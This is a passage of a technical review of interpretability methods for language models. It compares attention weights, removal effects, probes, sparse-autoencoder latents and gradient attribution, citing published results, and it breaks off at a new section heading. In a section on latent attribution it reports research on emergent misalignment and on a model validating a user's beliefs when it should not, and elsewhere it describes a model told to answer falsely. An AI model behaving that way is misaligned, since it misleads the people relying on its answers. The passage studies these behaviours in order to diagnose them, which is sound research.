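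### Is attention explanation?

The debate about attention and removal began with models simpler than transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. One attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicted from that average. This looks like a favorable case for attention, because each word has a single weight and no other attention layers follow.

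Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both ideas on ten datasets covering film reviews, news, hospital records, questions about texts and logical relations between sentences.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace removed each word in turn and compared the size of the change in the output with the word's attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ ranged from 0.05 for posts about baseball to 0.44 for some of the hospital records and some of the sentence pairs. Even at 0.44, the rankings agreed on only 72% of pairs. The test ignored the direction of each change, so a word that worked like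 token A would have increased the measured agreement.

Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset except the one about logical relations. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, agreement between attention and leave-one-out rose by about 0.375 on average. This suggests that mixing is the main cause. The LSTM's vector for "waste" can contain information about the whole review, so the weight on that vector doesn't apply to the word alone.

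In the second test, they kept the words' vectors fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model gave most of its attention to "waste", but nearly all of it could be moved to "was" without changing the prediction.

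In the one-head example, too, different weights can give the same output. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 also give 0.5, although A now gets no weight and C gets five times as much as before. Many combinations fit because there are three weights and only one output, so the output does not determine the weights. The original weights may still correctly describe what the head did.

Serrano and Smith published a similar study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, in the same year. In models that classified reviews and questions, they set an attention weight to zero and rescaled the others, as in the one-head example. They intervened at the attention layer itself, so earlier mixing could not explain a poor result for attention in this test. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in their main models it changed the predicted class in only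 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the relevant information appears in several places. Any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sports, as in the OR case. They therefore removed items one at a time, ranked by either gradient or attention weight, until the prediction changed. In every model that combined information from different words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

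### The replies

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged Jain and Wallace's second test. They argued that because the model computes its weights from the words, detaching the weights and choosing new ones for each text separately gives the search too much freedom. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, so the search can adjust about 179 weights per review while preserving only one prediction.

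They also checked whether the models needed attention. On the two news datasets, giving every word the same weight barely reduced performance, so shuffling the weights in those models proves little. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, although the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. To find out whether the new weights were equally meaningful, they gave different sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. Its F1 scores were:

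| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved the simple network's performance on all four tasks, and the alternative weights usually reduced it. The original weights therefore contained information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that they identify the words behind a particular prediction, because a word can be useful for the task in general and still make no difference to the output for one text.

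Wiegreffe and Pinter called the comparison with leave-one-out convincing and criticized the alternative weights instead. The low correlations between attention and leave-one-out therefore remain a problem for anyone who wants to use attention as a substitute for removal.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that methods designed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction are a better choice for that purpose than attention. Gradient and removal methods take account of the whole path from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step along it. Using attention doesn't save much computation either, because a gradient takes only one additional backward pass through the network.

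Bastings and Filippova report no new experiments, but they cite a result that is hard to reconcile with using attention as evidence of which words a model relied on. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to give little attention to a chosen set of words while still using those words to make predictions. Someone auditing such a model for discrimination could look at its attention and wrongly conclude that it ignored gendered words. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for its role inside the network, and they acknowledge that removing parts of the input can mislead when the shortened text is unlike anything in the training data.

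Text classification may be an unfair test of attention weights. In machine translation, replacing the learned weights with equal ones badly damages performance, so the weights matter there. The results from text classification may not carry over to transformers either, because attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer. Attention as a whole is therefore more important in these models, although individual weights are harder to interpret.

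### Is agreement with removal a fair test?

Weak agreement with leave-one-out counts against attention only if leave-one-out is the right standard, and Jain and Wallace said they did not regard it as ground truth. Under the contribution view, the analyst wants the removal effect, so a score that fails to predict it is a poor substitute. If the analyst instead wants to know which positions a head read from, the weights are exactly right, whatever happens after a deletion. In the OR case, for instance, the weights may show which sentence the head read from, although leave-one-out scores both zero.

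Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether established methods agree even with one another. They compared attention with LIME and with four methods based on gradients or similar calculations. Two of those were versions of SHAP. They used an LSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, with 500 texts from each. Averaging their results over the datasets gives these values of τ for agreement with LIME:

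| Method compared with LIME | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (rollout for DistilBERT) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| SHAP, using integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| SHAP, using DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.06 |

On the LSTM, attention was the outlier, as Jain and Wallace had found, but on the transformer it agreed with LIME as well as any other method did, because the other methods agreed with each other much less than they had on the LSTM. Even the two versions of SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other scores, since low agreement doesn't show which score is wrong.

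Kendall's τ may also exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose a text has 100 words and only five matter. If two methods agree perfectly on those five but order the other 95 at random, τ will be only about 0.10. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. Jain and Wallace had already answered this objection: noise from the unimportant words should also affect leave-one-out and gradients, yet these agreed fairly well with each other. Their answer holds for their LSTMs but not for DistilBERT, where nearly all the methods disagree with each other.

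These results weaken the case against attention, but they aren't evidence for it. If several methods disagree, most of them must be poor predictors of removal effects, and attention may be one of them. Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this measures how plausible an explanation looks, and a model may have relied on something no reader would expect. The top-k drop is a more direct test. Using it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on one language model and poorly on another.

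### Changing one weight and nothing else

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use a philosophical argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that attention weights alone can never causally explain a model's behavior. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing explains another if a surgical change to the first, one that leaves the other relevant variables alone, would change the second. They argue that nobody can make such a change to attention weights, because the weights depend on the layers before them and the rest of the system can't be held fixed.

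This argument seems too strong. A researcher can overwrite an attention weight while leaving every earlier activation as it was. Jain and Wallace did this when they shuffled the weights and kept the words' vectors fixed. Later activations do change, but the weight affects the output through them. Similarly, a drug trial doesn't hold the patient's blood chemistry constant if the drug works by changing it. The argument would also rule out activation patching, which overwrites an internal value in the same way.

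The argument is more convincing about the limits of experiments that overwrite attention weights. Overwriting a weight shows the effect of that weight, but the word at the same position may also influence the output through many other heads and the residual path. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the new weights may be a combination the model would never produce.

The weights must also sum to one, so a researcher can't change just one of them without breaking that rule. In the one-head example, a researcher who sets A's weight to zero and leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.1 finds no effect on the output. A researcher who rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25 finds an effect of −0.75. Serrano and Smith chose to rescale because a smaller total would shrink the output in a way that never happened in training. Their reason is sensible, but the resulting score includes the effect of giving B and C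 more weight.

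## Why can activations point to something else?

Activations include what attention weights leave out, such as the content a head copies and what the feedforward blocks do with it. But an analyst can also find a lot of information in them that has no influence on a particular answer, so removing a sentence from the input can change the activations considerably but barely affect the answer.

### From a change in activation to a change in output

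The gap is easiest to see at the last layer, where only a simple calculation separates the activation from the output. The log-odds of "no" are r · z, where z is the model's final vector and r, the readout direction, is the difference between its stored vectors for "no" and "yes". The effect of removing source s from context C is then

removal effect = r · z(C) − r · z(C without s) = r · [z(C) − z(C without s)]

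This is the dot product of the readout direction r and the change in the final activation. Any part of the change perpendicular to r does not affect the choice between "no" and "yes".

Suppose activations have two components and the readout direction is (1, 0). One sentence shifts the final activation by (0.2, 3), so its removal effect is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 3 = 0.2. Another shifts it by (1, 0), for a removal effect of 1. The first shift is about three times as long but has a fifth of the effect. Ranking the two sentences by how much they change the activation would therefore give the wrong order for this answer. The large change in the second component could still matter for a different pair of words, which would have a different readout direction.

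The formula is exact only if z is the vector that the model multiplies by its stored word vectors. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, models typically normalize the last layer's vector before this multiplication, and normalization can make a perpendicular change affect the output. For example, if a sentence shifts the vector from (3, 0) to (3, 4) and normalization divides each vector by its length, the first component falls from 1 to 0.6.

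Earlier layers have no fixed readout direction because later layers transform their activations before the output. The same paper presents the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a middle layer would affect the final layer, on average over 1,000 prompts. The lens uses this estimate to list the words that an activation tends to make more likely. The list is therefore based on the activation's effect on the output, but the average effect may not hold for the prompt an analyst wants to explain.

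### What a network encodes and what it uses

A linear probe predicts a label, such as whether a word is a noun, by calculating w · h + b from an activation h, with w and b fitted to examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that a successful probe does not show that the model depends on the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

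Researchers have not always distinguished the features a probe can detect from those the network uses. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), linear probes had a reputation for revealing features that the network used, while more complex probes risked inferring features that it did not use. But *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes detected a property about equally well whether or not the network's task required it.

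Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test of use. They trained a linear probe to find a property in BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measured its accuracy. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The results, in percent, were:

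| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting random directions | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
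| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Probes could identify where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Deleting the broad part of speech cut accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 points for deleting random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the prediction step, accuracy recovered, which suggests that they had deleted little else of importance.

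Grammatical relations show the largest drop, but the evidence for them is weaker. Removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions caused almost as large a drop. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

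Whether a network uses a property also depends on the task. In these tests BERT could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, accuracy fell from 57.71% to 56.19% after they removed information about where phrases end, and to 57.27% after they removed random directions instead. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

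Elazar and colleagues' deletion method is also flawed, so its figures for individual properties may not be reliable. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), deleting random directions did more damage than their method in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. The distinction between encoded and used information doesn't depend on the original method.

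### Latents that detect and latents that act

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation x with many latents, each of which has a value aᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ b_dec + Σ aᵢ dᵢ

The function σ sets most values to zero, so only a few latents are active for a given input. An analyst can ablate latent i by subtracting aᵢdᵢ from the activation. At the last layer, if we ignore normalization, this would lower the log-odds by aᵢ × (r · dᵢ). So a latent can be highly active but have no effect on the log-odds if its direction dᵢ is perpendicular to the readout r.

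Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, but those texts may not show how it affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents one score for their inputs and another for their effect on the output. The input score measures how well the words that activate a latent match the words its direction points to in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures how much more likely those vocabulary words become when the latent is amplified.

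Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third mostly had the reverse. One early latent was active on the word "primary". Arad and colleagues steered with it by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Moderate steering produced nothing about the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later latent had an input score of zero, but steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Choosing latents with high output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

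A low output score shows only that a latent does not directly promote its own words. The model may still use the latent in other ways. The "primary" latent, for example, probably passes information to later layers, which combine it with the rest of the text before they affect the output.

In a real network, as in the two-component example, latents of similar size can have very different effects on a word. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to find latents whose directions point to a coherent group of output words. They compared the effect of setting each one to zero with the effect of zeroing another latent of matched size, active at the same position. The median change in a word's logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected latents, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. They measured only the logit of a word linked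 to the selected latent, so the other latents may have had effects elsewhere.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe and the model it reads rely on the same latents in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true, in a version of Gemma 2 told to answer falsely. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The top 200 latents in each ranking had only 22 in common, which is more than the 2 or so expected by chance but still a small overlap.

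Ablating 16 latents from the overlap changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating latents that only the probe ranked highly changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The latents specific to the probe mainly shifted the probe's reading. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The ablations did not make the model more truthful. In one test of 800 statements, they changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only 4 times.

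Part of the mismatch arose because the probe ranking ignored how active each latent was. A latent can closely match the probe's weights but rarely be active on these statements. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for activity, the top 16 latents changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the original ranking.

### Estimating an ablation without running it

Ablating every latent separately is often impractical because each ablation requires another run of the model, and sparse autoencoders at OpenAI typically have about two million latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated the effects from a gradient, which one backward pass provides for all latents at once.

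They measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability of a given response. Ablation here means replacing an activation's component along a latent's direction d with its average over many prompts. If a is the activation, ā is that average activation and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, then

change in loss ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A high score means that ablating the latent should make the response less likely. A latent scores high only if the response is sensitive to its direction and the latent is unusually active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that a gradient alone identifies latents that could cause a response, while this product, called attribution, identifies those that probably did.

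They tested attribution in two case studies. In one, training on inaccurate health information had made a model behave badly on unrelated topics too, a problem known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of this model's responses, each with a good and a bad response to the same prompt. In the other, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. In each case they selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the bad and good responses. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

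They then suppressed each latent in the misbehaving model or amplified it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new responses. In both case studies, and for both suppression and amplification, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behavior, and the average change was larger.

The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both studies. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either group of 100. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments. An analyst who looked only at these might have labeled it "politics". But steering with it produced provocative and aggressive writing, often with violent rhetoric.

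This is good evidence that attribution finds latents that can control a behavior. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from gradients, because the selection methods also used different data. Attribution compared good and bad responses from one model, while the activation difference compared two models that could differ in ways unrelated to the behavior. A closer comparison would have ranked latents by how their activations differed between the same good and bad responses.

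### Where the gradient estimate fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays nearly constant as the activation moves to its average value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this assumption fails on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of a latent's value, which is 6 on this prompt and 0 on average. Ablating the latent lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the formula gives a fall of only 0.015.

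Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyzed this error for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Let M be the output score, and suppose an intervention changes an activation a by δ. Then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The gradient term ∇M · δ is the usual estimate of an ablation's effect. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activations change. If M(a) = a² and an ablation changes a from 1 to 0, the gradient term is −2, while the true change is −1. Adding the second-derivative term, which is 1, gives the exact change.

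Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the network's later response rather than from the curvature of the neuron or head under study. For individual neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

The second-derivative term costs about three times as much as an ordinary backward pass, so Zhang and Wang suggest using it selectively. They first estimate every effect with gradients and then calculate

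reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score near 0 means the gradient estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Only components with doubtful estimates then need correcting. For large changes, the method divides the path from a to a + δ into several steps and corrects each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

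### What natural prompts cannot show

Gradients require access to the network's internals and an extra backward pass. Many analysts choose latents more simply, by checking which ones tend to be active when the model behaves in a certain way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence generally cannot determine what an intervention would do.

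Natural prompts do not show how the output responds along directions in which the activations never vary. Suppose two prompts give activations (p, q) of (0, 0) and (1, 0), and outputs of 0 and 1. The formulas p, p + 5q and p − 5q all fit both prompts exactly, but raising q by 1 would change the output by 0, 5 or −5 respectively.

To state the result in general, let H be the activation on a natural prompt, F(H) the output and Δ(H) the change an intervention makes to the activation. Guo and colleagues want to know the intervention's average first-order effect,

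α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Let V contain every direction that combines differences between activations on natural prompts. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V and one observed activation h₀, and define another possible output function:

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − h₀)

On every natural prompt, x − h₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F* gives the same output as F. No correlation, significance test or probe based on these prompts can distinguish the two functions. But under F*, the effect of the intervention is α + ζ · ū, where ū is the average change the intervention makes. If ū lies even partly outside V, we can choose ζ to give any effect, positive or negative.

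The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The intervention adds a change to the activation and leaves the later computation as it was.
- The probe's target is the model's own output, apart from rescaling and noise that averages zero for any given activation.
- The output function is smooth and does not grow faster than a polynomial, and the averages in the proof are finite.
- The analyst cannot rule out functions that differ from F by a linear term.

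The last assumption matters most because someone with the network's weights can rule out F* and calculate the gradient of F directly. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn from activations and outputs on undisturbed runs, but it doesn't limit what they can learn about a model whose weights are available.

The theorem also applies only when the intervention leaves V. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering change lay outside V, but this is partly because they compared small groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so V had at most 10 dimensions in a space of thousands. With enough varied prompts, V might fill the whole space, and then it would no longer apply.

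### Three reasons a probe can mispredict an intervention

A second result from Guo and colleagues holds even when V fills the space. It concerns a linear probe, which fits a straight line from a latent's activity to the output. Multiplying the line's slope by the average change in activity gives the probe's prediction, ρ, for an intervention. The difference between this and the gradient estimate is exactly

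ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, is the error from using one slope fitted across prompts instead of the output's average local slope. The omitted-variable term, c, arises when activations that vary together on natural prompts do not change together in the intervention. The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the intervention tends to make larger changes on prompts where the output is more sensitive, or on prompts where it is less sensitive.

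Guo and colleagues illustrate each term with a small example. The one for c is equivalent to the two bridge sensors that always agree, with a program that copies the north sensor and a probe that reads the south one. The last column below adds the average change in output from actually carrying out the intervention:

| Nonzero term | Output and observed values | Intervention | Probe | Gradient | Actual |
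|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | h³, with h = −1 or 1 | Add 1 to h | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | North sensor, always equal to south | Add 1 to south only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | h²/4, with h = 0 or 2 | Set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last example, the probe is exactly right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. The decomposition explains why a probe differs from the gradient estimate, but the gradient estimate can also differ from the result of an ablation. Only running the ablation can show which of the two is closer to its result.

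### Testing the predictions

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on four models, using tasks such as arithmetic and naming the language of a country. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The table shows how often each method predicted the direction of the change, and how well its predictions correlated with the actual changes:

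| Model | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probes score below 50% because they read only the last position of the prompt. If a latent is active only at earlier positions, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count that as wrong. Probes that average over all positions mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. So probes do poorly here even without this problem, though not as poorly as one would conclude from the scores of 17% to 35%. The correlations for the two Gemma models show that gradients predict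 the direction of an effect much better than its size.

Gradient estimates were almost exact for very small steering changes. When the change was as large as a latent's maximum activation, the error exceeded half the predicted effect for 4% to 24% of the latents that an observational method had selected. At five times that size, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

A prompt given to Gemma-2-9B shows how a ranking based on natural prompts can mislead. The model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that the observational method ranked first raised this only to 0.353, while zeroing the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the change to the activations was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule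 that required gradients to do better on the task, so it does not show how common the problem is.

In a broader test, they used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe weights. The gradient sets also had larger effects than those chosen by the observational method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty was large enough that the two methods may be equally good on average. Researchers can therefore use evidence from natural prompts to find useful candidates, but it doesn't guarantee their effects.

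Guo and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues, and the OpenAI researchers all intervened on latents inside the network and left the input intact. Their experiments compare reading activations with changing them, and do not show that scores for words or sentences are better than those for latents. Removing input does avoid the particular problem in the theorem, because the analyst runs the shortened prompt and observes the output instead of predicting it from other prompts.

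### Interventions need controls too

An intervention on activations can change the output for reasons unrelated to the information under study. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested this in *What Would Falsify It?* with multiple-choice questions that included a sentence naming a wrong answer as an expert's conclusion. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which answer the sentence named with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening on that direction affected the output more than intervening on a random direction of matching geometry, which would usually count as evidence that the model used the information.

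Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the answers named in the prompts, and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Intervening on this meaningless direction with changes of comparable size reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which answer the prompt named, and the comparison with a random direction had not shown this.

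## Are the scores unrelated, or can one predict another?

Attention weights and removal effects disagree so often that one might call them orthogonal. "Orthogonal" could mean that they measure different things, that neither determines the other, or that they are uncorrelated, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

An attention weight describes where a head reads from, while a removal effect describes how the output changes without a source. Neither determines the other. In the one-head example, token A has a weight of 0.6 and a removal effect of −0.75. If its value were 2 instead of 0, its weight would still be 0.6, but its removal effect would be 0.45. If all three tokens had the same value, every removal effect would be zero, whatever the weights.

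Two scores can measure different quantities, with neither determining the other, and still be correlated, as height and weight usually are. Only measurement can show whether attention and removal effects are correlated, and the answer may depend on the model, the text and how the analyst combines the attention heads.

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r. If we subtract the mean from each list of scores and treat the lists as vectors, r is the cosine of the angle between them, so a correlation of zero means the vectors are orthogonal. r² is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

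Attention weights and removal effects can be related even when their correlation is zero. This is easy to overlook because the weights cannot be negative, while removal effects can. Suppose four sentences have attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and removal effects of 0.1, −0.1, 3 and −3. The correlation is zero because the weights don't predict the direction of each effect, even though they perfectly predict its size.

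### Eleven models, the same questions

Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, wanted to know when measurements on an open model can explain a closed one. They compared eleven models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All are older than today's leading models. They could read the internals of the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1-8B. For the other six, they had only the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because those services don't provide log-probabilities.

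Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage. They removed one segment of the prompt at a time, such as the instructions, the question or a sentence of the passage, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true". They removed 27,516 segments in all, and also a random sample of 10,000 single words.

For attention, they took the weights from the last position before the answer, averaged them over all heads and layers, and added them up for each segment. They also tried the maximum weight and attention rollout. The table gives the median r² between pairs of models on BoolQ:

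| What is compared | Sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Both models' removal effects | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Both models' average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the change in both models' final activations | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| How closely that change follows each model's readout direction | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| One model's average attention and another's removal effects | 0.002 | 0.002 |

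The first two rows cover all 55 pairs of models, and the next three cover the ten pairs of open models. For the open pairs, the median for removal effects on sentences was 0.399. So the open models distribute their attention in nearly the same way but often depend on different sentences. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers had little in common with the others', attended to the same tokens.

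The two rows on activations suggest why. Deleting a given sentence shifts different models' activations by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the readout, and removal effects depend on that direction.

Chlenski and colleagues found the same pattern on three other benchmarks: ANLI (judging whether one text follows from another), WinoGrande (choosing the right word to fill a blank), and RACE (reading exams). At the median, attention in one model never explained more than about 5% of another's removal effects. They call this an access-validity inversion. Attention is very stable across models but predicts removal effects poorly. Measuring attention requires access to a model's internals, whereas someone with only log-probabilities can measure removal effects directly.

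The method of combining heads also matters. Average and maximum attention agreed fairly well (r² between 0.67 and 0.96), but rollout had an r² of at most 0.054 with either. Because two summaries of the same attention weights can be almost uncorrelated, a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to attention in general.

### What the controls change

Two models might agree on removal effects just because deleting the question disrupts both of them. To measure how much agreement arises this way, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among segments with the same role and position, taken from prompts with the same right answer and the same answers from both models. The r² fell from 0.451 to 0.175, and the remaining agreement came almost entirely from the question. For passage sentences alone, r² fell from 0.404 to 0.017, so the matched features explain little of the agreement about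 the passage.

Every model was run five times to see how much of the disagreement was noise. The open models gave identical results each time. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the noisiest pair, and noise alone would have limited their r² to 0.913. Noise therefore explains very little of the disagreement over removal effects.

The comparison between log-odds and removal effects is less solid, because two models that usually answer correctly will have similar log-odds just from separating true statements from false ones. Agreement on log-odds fell from 0.718 to 0.498 among questions whose answer was "true", and to 0.407 among those whose answer was "false". Agreement on removal effects stayed at about 0.43 in both groups. Within each group, on the questions both models answered correctly, the models agreed more on removal effects than on log-odds, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "true" and 0.508 against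 0.197 for "false".

The similarity in attention may also come partly from the layout of the prompt. The similarity in the size of the activation change was still 0.681, down from 0.843, after shuffling among segments with the same role and position, because deleting an instruction changes every model's activations a lot. The layout probably raises the similarity in attention in the same way, since the question draws the most attention.

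Attention predicts removal effects better when their direction is ignored. Average attention explained 19.9% of the variation in the size of another model's removal effects. On passage sentences it explained 13.6%, or 11.4% after adjusting for sentence length. The size of the activation change explained 42.5% on the same sentences. But measuring that change requires deleting the sentence and rerunning the model, so it saves no work over measuring the open model's removal effect directly.

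### From two models to one

Chlenski and colleagues tabulate figures comparing attention with removal, but always with attention from one model and removal effects from another. These figures could be low because the two models depend on different sentences, even if each model's attention matched its own removal effects.

The similarity in attention limits how far this could be true. Let a be the correlation between two models' attention, and b the correlation between the first model's attention and the second model's removal effects. The correlation between the second model's own attention and its own removal effects can then be at most

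ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Among open models, the median a² is 0.904 and the median b² is 0.005. For a pair with exactly these values, the correlation can be at most 0.38 (r² = 0.14), so average attention would explain at most 14% of the variation in the same model's removal effects. The limits are much looser for the size of the effects. There the median b² is 0.199, and the r² within one model could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.49.

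One model's removal effects predict another model's much better than its attention does. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which passage sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. They first ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other two thirds, the models agreed 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the models agreed.

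This works mainly for "true" answers, which usually depend on one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting text cannot reveal that. Qwen was also a poor guide to another model's mistakes unless Qwen made the same ones.

### A coefficient for every head

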